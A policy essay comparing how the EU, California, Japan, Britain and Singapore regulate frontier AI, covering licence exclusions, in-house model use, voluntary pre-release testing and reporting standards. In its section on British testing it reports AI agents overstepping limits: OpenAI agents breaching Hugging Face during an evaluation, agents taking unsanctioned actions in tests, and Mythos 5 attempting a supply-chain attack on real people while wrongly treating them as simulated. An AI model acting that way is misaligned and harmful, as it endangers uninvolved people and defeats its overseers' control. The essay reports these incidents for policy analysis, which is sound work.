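Meta excluded the EU from the release of its multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, in April 2025, as IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* (2025) reported. Meta's usage policy withholds the licence from people domiciled in the EU and from companies with their principal place of business there, but not from end users of products that contain the models.

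A start-up in Berlin may not build a product on Llama 4's multimodal models, but a rival in Boston may build the same product and sell it in Berlin. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* even allows the Boston firm to use engineers in an EU office to build it. European developers therefore lose an opportunity, while European consumers are still exposed to whatever risks the model has.

The exclusion probably doesn't take Meta out of the AI Act either, because Meta expressly allows non-EU companies to sell products built on the model in Europe. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer stays outside the rules only if it has clearly excluded both use and distribution of the model in the EU, including as part of other companies' products. If another firm then builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, that firm becomes the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties.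 Caution about privacy law, or a wish to make a point to Brussels, seems a better explanation for the exclusion than an attempt to avoid safety tests.

As of August 2026, Meta's EU restriction, the best-known exclusion, still applied to Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. Meta has since moved on to a newer model family, Muse, and its FAQ mentions no EU restriction for those models.

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, adopted a broader exclusion. Its January 2025 licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, a model that generates three-dimensional objects, did not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). Tencent repeated the exclusion in September 2025 for Hunyuan Image 3.0, which generates pictures. A complete exclusion like this fits the Commission's guidelines much better than Meta's does.

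In practice a licence can't stop a download. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that models cross borders easily, especially when their weights are published. It also reports an argument that companies will exploit the Act's geographical scope while still serving EU customers. A student in Warsaw can copy Hunyuan Image 3.0 from someone in Tokyo within minutes, and Tencent would still have a legal defence.

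### What Japan's absence from Tencent's list shows

Japan is not on Tencent's list, but its AI Promotion Act can't be the reason, because Tencent wrote the January licence months before Japan passed the Act. Japan's absence from the list therefore doesn't show that soft law keeps models available.

The list doesn't match the places with strict AI law either. It includes the United Kingdom, where frontier developers' commitments are voluntary. It also includes South Korea, whose AI law did not take effect until January 2026, a year after the first of these licences, although a company might have been preparing for it. The United States is not on the list, despite California's AI laws. Tencent gives no reasons in its licences. Privacy, copyright or online safety law may explain its choice better, or its lawyers may have judged some courts riskier than others.

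Still, Japan's absence from the licence's exclusions shows that in 2025 Tencent did not see enough legal risk there to exclude it. Japanese businesses could use models that European ones could not, which gave them a commercial advantage. Those models were not necessarily safer, since a developer that stays out of Europe has no European test results to share. If a much more capable model came with the same licence, Japan would get both access to it and the full risk.

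### Models that never leave the company

A developer can profit from a model without releasing it in any market, by having it write code or design the next model. Developers already use models internally for a time before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before its release, and Pistillo cites METR's estimate that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

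It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such internal use. The answer depends on whether the developer is using an AI model or an AI system, which is a model plus the software, tools and permissions that let it act. The Act covers a system once its provider puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, Article 2 refers only to placing them on the market. On a plain reading, the Act therefore does not cover a model kept in-house.

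Pistillo argues that recital 97 avoids this problem. Under the recital, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market, so the provider's duties for the model apply too. A model needs access to code, data and computers before it can do much research, so nearly every serious in-house use would involve a system. He adds that on the plain reading, the Act would perversely cover in-house systems built on narrow models but leave out those built on the most capable ones.

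His argument must overcome several exceptions. The same recital exempts a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that trains next year's commercial chatbot seems essential to a product, but the AI Office would have to establish that. Article 2(8) also exempts research and development on a model before anyone puts it to use.

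Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly, drawing on EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small laboratory experiments, done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, from research aimed at a product. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour, but not a model that makes the company's next training run more efficient. He concedes that the line is unclear, since a scientific finding about how models learn may end up in a product a year later.

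If the imaginary company's engineers in Paris used the in-house model, the company would arguably be using an AI system in the EU. If only the San Francisco staff used it and sent their results to Paris, the Act might still apply, because it covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes how a company could try to avoid this by putting a human decision-maker between the AI's output and its use in Europe, then arguing that the output came from a person. The simplest way to escape the Act would be to cut the Paris office off from the model and its results.

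California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use, so companies that do business there have less to gain from the uncertainty in Europe. The Japanese government would learn of a model used only internally if the company chose to disclose it, but not otherwise.

### What banks did

Banks have had decades to look for lighter rules, and economists have measured the results. *When the cat's away the mice will play* (Ongena, Popov and Udell, 2013) examines whether strict regulation at home makes banks careful abroad or leads them to take risks there that they can't take at home. It covers 155 banks, about 9,600 firms and 1,976 localities in 16 countries of central and eastern Europe, a region where foreign banks held around 80% of bank assets by 2008.

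The researchers could not see which bank had refused which firm, so they mapped bank branches and assumed that firms deal with banks in their own town. They then compared towns within the same country. In the Czech Republic, for example, Belgian-owned banks dominate some towns and Austrian-owned banks others, but both face Czech rules and the Czech economy, so any remaining difference in lending could reflect regulation in Belgium and Austria. The researchers counted a firm as riskier if no outside auditor had checked its accounts, which was true of about half the firms.

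In the 2011 version of their paper, Ongena and colleagues found that banks lent more readily to unaudited firms abroad when their home countries placed tighter restrictions on side activities such as insurance, securities and real estate. An unaudited firm was 6.9% less likely to be refused a loan if its local banks came from a country at the strict end of the sample (the 75th percentile) than from one at the lax end (the 25th). There was no such difference for audited firms. Tighter capital rules at home had a similar but weaker association with lending abroad, mostly where home supervision was poor.

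The result for competition was the opposite. Banks from countries that shielded them from competitors were more selective about risky borrowers abroad, perhaps because comfortable profits at home gave them more to lose. So only some strict rules pushed risk abroad, and they did so more where supervisors were weak. The study did not establish the mechanism, and the effects were moderate.

Other studies look at the movement of money and ownership:

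- Houston, Lin and Ma, in *Regulatory arbitrage and international bank flows*, found strong evidence that banks moved funds to countries with fewer regulations. The data cover claims from 26 countries on 120 others, which grew from $1.3 trillion in 1990 to almost $34 trillion in 2007, according to slides by Houston and colleagues.
- Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, examined 916 cross-border takeovers between 1995 and 2012. The buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than their targets. In a post for LSE they concluded that some regulatory arbitrage may be no cause for concern.
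- Temesvary (2015), in *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows*, found it common when American banks lent across borders or entered a new market, and less common in lending by affiliates already there.

Houston and colleagues also found that light regulation attracted banks much more strongly to developed countries with strong property rights than to places where courts might not enforce contracts. Japan has light AI rules and reliable courts, so it would be among the first places to gain if AI developers behaved like banks.

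But the analogy with banking fails because the two sets of rules have different legal bases. *Foreign Investment, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Risk of U.S. Banking Organizations* explains that a bank's foreign subsidiary is a separate company under the host country's rules, while a foreign branch stays under the home country's. A bank can therefore change which law governs a loan by making it through a different legal entity. An AI developer can't escape its European duties by setting up a subsidiary in Tokyo, because those duties apply to what it sells in Europe.

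Loans and AI models also differ as products. A bank decides on each loan separately, so it can lend carefully in one country and carelessly in another. The banking evidence is therefore a better guide to deployment-level measures, such as user checks, than to model-level ones. A company under pressure in Europe could well check its users less strictly in Japan.

Finally, a bad loan in Brno mostly hurts the bank and its Czech customers, whereas harm from a misused model can easily cross borders. A strict regulator therefore has more reason to stay concerned about a developer that moves abroad than about a bank that lends there.

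### Real moves and threats to move

A threat to leave can weaken a rule even if nobody leaves. In the earlier example, the government gains 5 from keeping the rule if the company stays. If it would lose 8 when the company withdrew its service, and dropping the rule would bring no gain or loss, then keeping the rule is better on average only if the chance of departure is below 5 in 13, or about 38%. A company that would never leave can therefore get the rule dropped by convincing the government that there is a 50% chance it will leave.

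Companies have threatened to leave jurisdictions with strict rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI later signed the EU's code of practice and sells its models across Europe.

There is no documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or its training to escape the AI Act, and most were already in the United States or China before the Act existed. Companies have delayed products and written exclusions into licences, but the clearest cases began before the safety duties applied and concern image features, picture generators and a phone's AI functions. These delays and exclusions disadvantage Europeans, but they are weak evidence that safety rules drive frontier models away. Regulators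 should heavily discount threats to relocate and take threats to launch late more seriously, because companies have launched late before.

In-house use is harder to judge because it leaves no public trace. A company can do it without threatening anybody or giving up its European customers. For example, it can sell last year's model in Paris under the full rules while its staff in San Francisco use a better one. Japanese firms have called for rules that apply regardless of where a company is located, but a rule that applies only once a model is sold would not cover the in-house model in any country.

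## Do soft-law countries contribute to safety, or only benefit from others' rules?

Japan, the United Kingdom and Singapore do not require frontier developers to test their models, but each government funds an institute that works on AI safety. Whether these countries free-ride depends on how the institutes' work compares with what the countries gain from rules elsewhere.

Soft-law countries benefit mainly through safety, since their users get the same models that developers evaluate under European and Californian rules. Nobody has measured how much of this testing would have happened without the rules.

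Lighter rules save frontier developers little more than paperwork, because they have already paid for the European tests. The Japanese government saves the salaries of an enforcement team. Any gain in investment is more speculative. Japan's slogan is to become the "world's most AI-friendly country", according to *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, a report by the American think tank CSIS. However, no frontier developer is known to have moved to Japan to escape the AI Act.

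The three governments also avoid a dispute with the United States. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that Washington increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue. Brussels therefore faces diplomatic friction over its AI law that Tokyo and London do not.

### How voluntary testing works in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By the end of 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It also runs a fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. By February 2026 the fund had raised £27 million with its partners and paid for 60 projects.

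Testing starts with an agreement that the company is free to refuse. Google DeepMind signed a research memorandum with the institute in December 2025, and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to work with it on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Testers can get much more access than customers. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations it did not offer publicly, and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The researchers also tried to get around early versions of Anthropic's safeguards, and the company changed its defences based on what they found.

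Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how the arrangement works when a company cooperates. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

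The main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. Anthropic later gave the testers a newer version, which the institute reported also completed a second simulated network.

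The tests soon became too easy, so the institute built harder ones with the help of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the target was a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and nobody was defending the network, so the results measure what the models can do, which is more than an ordinary customer could get from them.

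A company that declines to take part faces no penalty. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the institute, though comparable American organisations did get access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The British government did not criticise Anthropic and pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". The institute can still test a model after launch, but that is too late for the company to fix its safeguards before people use the model.

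### Which governments got the strongest models

Britain often got access to AI models sooner than the EU, even though only the EU has binding AI law. In April 2026, Germany's cybersecurity agency was talking to Anthropic about Mythos but could not test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, and the Commission did not answer a question about whether its AI Office had access. In May, OpenAI was in talks to give the Commission a model that could find security flaws, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing two frontier models.

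| Model (2026) | UK institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Tested before deployment | No confirmed access |
| Claude Mythos 5, by June | Tested by late July | Began testing in September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Not given before release | Not given as of September |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Tested before release | Access within about a week of release |

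The Next Web notes that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. If its safeguards were on, ENISA would learn much less about what the model can do than the British testers did from their version.

The AI Act gave the EU weak authority over Mythos in the spring, because its duties apply mainly to models on the European market and Anthropic had limited Mythos to chosen partners. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, thought it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that was blocked in the EU but used to hack systems there. The British institute needed only Anthropic's consent to test Mythos, whether or not it was on sale anywhere.

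OpenAI disclosed in a blog post on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation for which it had reduced the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

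OpenAI's notification to the EU is consistent with Benifei's complaint if OpenAI sent it after the post. The Commission could not yet enforce the reporting duty in July, so the episode is weak evidence of how quickly it will learn of incidents now that it can impose fines.

The US government has the most influence over access to AI models, even though its own testing is voluntary. Five developers let the Commerce Department examine their models before release, through an office with no statutory authority and fewer than 200 staff, according to The Next Web. The White House finalised a testing framework in August but has not made it public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The US can also cut off other governments' access. In June it barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5. Anthropic had to disable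 both models worldwide until the end of the month, and even its own staff abroad lost access, according to Techzine.

### What Japan and Singapore supply

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024. That September it published one guide to evaluating AI safety and another to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. CSIS reports that a July 2025 vision paper made an evaluation framework for AI systems a strategic goal, with healthcare and robotics as priorities. This work may help a Japanese hospital choose diagnostic software, but it does not show whether the newest frontier model can help an attacker break into the hospital's network.

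The Japanese institute is best known for guidance and methods, and it has published no tests comparable to Britain's of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. This is partly because no government body outside the United States and Britain had access to Mythos in April. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that in June the Japanese government published a draft revision of its AI plan, which sought closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers with Mythos in mind. Japan was asking for help from the companies whose models worried it, and some companies had not cooperated with its inquiries.

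Japan contributes more in two other areas. As G7 president in 2023, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In 2025 its AI Safety Institute also joined an international exercise that tested models' safeguards in ten languages, including Japanese. European rules give developers little reason to run such tests in Japanese, so this work adds to safety.

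Singapore, with about six million people, does much of the same work. Its AI safety institute is based at Nanyang Technological University, in a research centre that the government funded with S$50 million. A government-backed foundation also publishes Project Moonshot, a free toolkit for testing language models. In July 2025, several countries' institutes jointly tested AI agents, with Singapore leading the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain leading those for cyberattacks. For a small country, that is a fair share of a collective effort.

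### Weighing what they give against what they get

Japan is the easiest of the three to accuse of free-riding. It is one of the world's largest economies and could afford a testing team like Britain's. Its Act has not made any developer run a test, so when Japanese users get a carefully evaluated model, the credit belongs to the developer, to EU or California rules, or to British testers.

Britain pays for testing but relies on other governments for the threat of punishment. No British official could fine a developer for ignoring the institute's findings, but the EU or California might, and British users benefit from that threat. Parliament also struggles to oversee the institute. In September 2026 the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter to the institute's director that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

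Testing can also create risks for people abroad. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute ran 122 cyber tests in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In one of them, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the test (tampering with software that other people install). The institute found no resulting harm, but any victims could have been in any country, including those with strict rules.

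The timing of Britain's model tests supports the argument that it supplies something strict regimes lack. Britain's AI Safety Institute was testing models before release by February 2024, eighteen months before the EU's duties applied. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Britain could not have been relying on European tests in that period, because EU law did not yet require any.

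The AI Security Institute also studies models from developers that have made no commitments to the EU. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the institute can test it without an agreement with the developer. In 2026 it found that two leading Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. No Chinese developer has signed the EU's code of practice, so EU regulators would struggle to learn this from companies' reports.

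The institute's main testing software, Inspect, has been open source since 2024, so the AI Office or any government can use it for free. The institute can also help companies, because government testers have national security information that developers lack, as CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out. The same article warns that companies may face a patchwork of overlapping tests if every government develops its own standards.

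Britain has also been open about its own failure. After the July incident, the institute's researchers reran the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. Every regulator that relies on tests needs to know this, because a developer could otherwise dismiss bad behaviour by arguing that the model thought it was in a test.

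On this evidence, Britain complements the strict regimes in evaluation and free-rides on them in enforcement. Its institute pays for the kind of work in the earlier example, a deeper test that is worth its cost to Europe and Japan together but to neither alone. How much the EU gains depends on whether the AI Office uses the results, and its public steps so far, which are requests for information, don't show whether it does. Japan free-rides more clearly on frontier testing, though not on testing in Japanese. Singapore contributes a lot for its size, and it is hard to see what more it could do about frontier models on its own.

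### Would voluntary access survive without binding law elsewhere?

A company deciding whether to give Britain its model for testing weighs the cost against the benefits and the consequences of refusing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test costs the company 4 in staff time and delay, and brings free expertise and public trust worth 3. Without the threat of a binding law, the company would refuse. But if refusing makes a binding British law 20 percentage points more likely, and that law would cost the company 10, refusing has an expected cost of 2. Cooperating is then worth 5, more than its cost of 4, so the company cooperates.

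European law affects this calculation less directly, because it already exists and a company's refusal to cooperate with Britain cannot trigger it. But the EU's code requires outside evaluation in most cases, and a company that has prepared a model for one set of outside testers can give it to another at lower cost. If that cuts the cost from 4 to 2, the company cooperates with Britain even if no British law is expected. Repealing the European rules would then make British access less likely, even with no change in British rules.

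The events of 2024 don't settle whether Britain's early access to AI models depended on stricter rules abroad. Companies gave that access before any strict regime could enforce a testing duty, which suggests they had their own reasons. But EU governments and the Parliament had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the companies knew that binding rules were coming.

Events in September 2026 provide better evidence. European duties were enforceable throughout the month, yet access to new models varied widely. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to the British institute before release, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to neither the institute nor ENISA. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the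 British institute until US authorities had tested them. An unnamed official told Politico this was because "they're American companies", Stan reported.

*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the administration dropped the request in October. By 1 December the institute had published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. American policy can explain why access closed and reopened, but European law cannot, because it did not change between September and October. In the invented example, if the company's home government would impose a penalty of 6 for sharing, the company refuses to share, whatever London or Brussels threatens.

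If strict rules abroad were repealed, companies would therefore probably still share models voluntarily when the testers' expertise was useful to them, but would be less willing when a test might delay a launch. An unfriendly US government is a bigger threat to this access. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious", The Next Web reported.

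Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defends the voluntary system but has not ruled out putting testing into law. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the government was also preparing in October to call for international regulation. A British law could bar companies from selling untested models in the UK, which would give the institute leverage over products like ChatGPT. It would give little leverage over a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to selected American organisations. ENISA did not have that model either, although the EU's law was already in force.

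## Are technical standards and reporting forms making the regimes converge?

Countries with different laws can still push companies towards the same conduct. Differences between statutes matter less if firms in Osaka and Lyon build software to one technical standard, or if OpenAI sends every government the same report. So far, standards have legal force only in the EU, and they cover products such as hiring software, not frontier models. Frontier developers share a reporting form, but nobody checks their answers.

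### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something that companies are free to ignore, but EU law gives some standards a special status. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard for a law, reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. It is then a harmonised standard, and the law presumes that a product which meets it also meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the product must show that it breaks the law.

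The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, sets out a quality management system, meaning the procedures and records a company uses to keep its AI products compliant. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, but it had no legal effect until the Commission cited it, unchanged, in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Once the Act's duties for hiring software apply, a company that follows EN 18286 will be presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A competitor can still comply using its own methods, but it will have to show that they meet those requirements.

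The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies less protection than harmonised standards would, because the Commission reserves the presumption of conformity for those standards. Article 55 of the Act lets developers of systemic-risk models rely on the code until a harmonised standard for their duties exists, but none is in preparation. The ten subjects on which the Commission has requested standards, from risk management to cybersecurity, all concern high-risk systems.

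### Who writes the standards, and how late they are

Two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write most European standards. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join it through their national bodies. Commission officials attend meetings but do not draft the standards. Unelected experts therefore write texts that can reverse the burden of proof under EU law. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the organisations involved more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

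The international bodies ISO and IEC work in parallel, and their members include Japan's national standards body. Under a long-standing agreement, CEN can adopt an ISO standard in full, which gives Japan a way to influence European practice without changing its own laws. The Commission says it prefers international standards where they fit, but it rejected the best-known one, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, because the standard's goals and definitions did not match the Act. JTC 21 had to write EN 18286 instead.

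The European standards are very late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC let a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard to skip its final vote if public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the target. The draft on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, was due for consultation in February 2025 but went out in May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The cybersecurity standard is due on 12 January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, so both will miss the target. When the European Union (2026) amended the AI Act, it blamed the late standards for part of the compliance burden.

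Britain, a soft-law country, has already adopted the one finished standard for the EU AI Act. BSI, the national standards body, published it as BS EN 18286 on 23 July 2026, according to its *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). Britain remains a member of CEN and CENELEC, whose members publish European standards as national ones. British law does not require anyone to follow the standard. A British firm that sells hiring software in France still has a good reason to use it, and may well use it for customers in Leeds too. If so, British customers get European procedures, but neither they nor the British government can enforce them.

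None of this has much effect on how OpenAI tests a frontier model for weapons-related capabilities. JTC 21 might eventually write a standard for such testing, but at its current pace the tests could be several model generations old by the time the standard is published.

### The Hiroshima code and its form

For frontier developers, the main shared instrument is the voluntary code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. It lists 11 actions, including assessing risks before release and reporting incidents. In February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a form on which companies describe how they follow the code.

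The code has spread widely on paper. By March 2026 the group of countries supporting the process had 66 members, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by the advocacy group CAIDP. In Japan, a summary by AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 shows that the panel behind the AI Promotion Act wanted the state's own guidelines to follow it. Joining the process does not oblige a government to supervise anybody.

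The questionnaire covers seven areas: risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and the advancement of human and global interests, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The first question was how a company defines and classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks", as Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows. Companies answer in their own words. The form takes about three to four hours to complete, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

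In May 2026 the OECD released a simpler version, with different questions for companies that train models and companies that only use them. Participation grew, and by the end of November the OECD's public list had 60 reports, 35 of them published since the start of October. Most of the new ones come from organisations that have nothing to do with frontier AI, such as the Paris public transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have each reported twice. Google probably has too, since it took part in the first round and the list has one unnamed American entry in each round.

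Several important developers have never reported, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies. The OECD (2026) announced that more than fifty organisations, including Amazon and Mistral AI, had promised in May to use the new form. Amazon had reported in 2025, but neither company had used the new form by the end of November, and no one can penalise them for that.

The OECD publishes the reports in full without reviewing or verifying them, so it would publish a company's claim to have tested every model thoroughly even if the company had tested none. It lists participants under a "Hiroshima" brand, but warns that this doesn't certify that a company follows the code.

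The reports still have some value. An OECD analysis of the early ones found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. That finding relies on what companies wrote in their reports, and participation was voluntary. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) concluded that the first round was useful to companies both internally and externally. They also found that the form's flexibility let very different organisations take part but made their answers hard to compare, and that it was unclear who the reports were for.

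The form most plausibly improves safety through its effect inside the company. To fill it in, someone has to ask the security team what it does about stolen model weights, and may discover that it does very little. This probably helps a firm like Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, more than it helps Anthropic, which already employs people to write about these subjects.

### One topic in three documents

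The Hiroshima code, the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 have largely converged on which risks they cover. All three include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and some version of AI escaping human control. But they differ a great deal in what a developer has to do about those risks.

| Evaluating dangerous capabilities | Hiroshima code and form | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
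|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the danger | Broad list, including models that copy themselves | Four named risks, including harmful manipulation | Incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage |
| The developer's task | Describe its testing | Run state-of-the-art tests and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Write its own method, publish it and follow it |
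| Outside testers | A question about whether it uses them | Needed in most cases | Must disclose how far it used them |
| Who sees the results | The public, as far as the company chooses | The AI Office, in confidence | The public, in summary; the state, for internal use |
| Penalty for poor testing | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, mainly for breaking its own method |

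Suppose the imaginary San Francisco company has two employees spend an afternoon testing whether its new model helps people make pathogens. The company could answer the question on the Hiroshima form by reporting that test. The test might also be enough in California if the company committed to no more in its own framework, but it would fall well short of the state of the art expected in Europe.

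Officials often compare regimes with a "crosswalk", a table that matches each clause of one document to the nearest clause of another. In 2024, Japan's AI Safety Institute and the American standards agency NIST published crosswalks between two voluntary documents, Japan's guidelines for business and NIST's risk management framework. A crosswalk saves a compliance team a lot of reading, but it would match "describe your testing" with "run state-of-the-art tests" because both concern testing. A company that treated the two as equivalent would misunderstand its duty.

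Developers have made their own crosswalks. OpenAI wrote a single framework for the EU and California, which shows that one document can serve two strict regimes by including everything that either requires. Developers could easily add a voluntary form to such a document, but replacing the document with the form would drop most of the document's content.

### One evaluation, one report

On 11 November 2026, the Japanese working group reviewing the AI Promotion Act heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Google, and the Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

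Anthropic Japan told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient, 日本時事新聞 reported. It supported binding rules that would apply only to developers of the most advanced models and require them to report serious incidents and produce a risk report every six months. It also wanted every country to accept a single model evaluation and a single report, and proposed that reports under the Hiroshima process count towards legal reporting duties.

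This only partly fits Anthropic's earlier positions. Axios (2025) reported that in July 2025 the company proposed a transparency framework that governments could use at state, federal or international level, and argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods become outdated within months. By 2026 it wanted governments to be able to block dangerous models, with fines tied to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. If the 2025 argument is right, it is also a problem for the new proposal, because a common evaluation would become outdated just as fast and several governments would have to agree before anyone could replace it.

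Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the proposal, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong. The company already writes Hiroshima reports and a framework for California and other regimes, so a rule that counted them would require little extra work from it.

The proposal could raise safety by making thorough evaluations cheaper. In an example with invented numbers, a thorough evaluation costs a developer 10, and each further country that insists on its own version adds 3, so the developer pays 19 to cover four countries. If the other three accept the first evaluation and require only paperwork costing 0.5 each, the developer pays 11.5.

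The saving matters most for a small market. If a developer earns only 2 from a country, it would rather leave than pay 3 for a separate evaluation, but it would stay if the evaluation cost 0.5. Small countries could then have a binding testing duty without losing access to the model. The lower cost could also bring in developers that now avoid strict regimes. In return for the 7.5 the developer saves, governments could ask for something such as a deeper test that none of them would require alone.

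The same arrangement can lower safety. Suppose one of the four countries accepts an evaluation that costs 4, and all of them have promised to accept whatever any one of them accepts. The developer then does the cheaper evaluation and pays 5.5 in total. Every country gets the weaker testing, including the one that used to require thorough testing, so that country's regime would be diluted even though its statute had not changed.

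Which of these happens depends on what governments agree to accept from each other. Older agreements suggest safer designs than Anthropic's slogan alone implies:

- **Accept the tester.** Under an agreement between the EU and Japan that took effect in 2002, an approved Japanese body can check certain products, such as radio equipment, against European rules. Europe accepts the check and keeps its rules.
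- **Accept the data.** Since 1981 OECD countries have accepted each other's safety tests on chemicals if the laboratory followed common methods and good practice. National inspectors visit the laboratories, and each government still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical.
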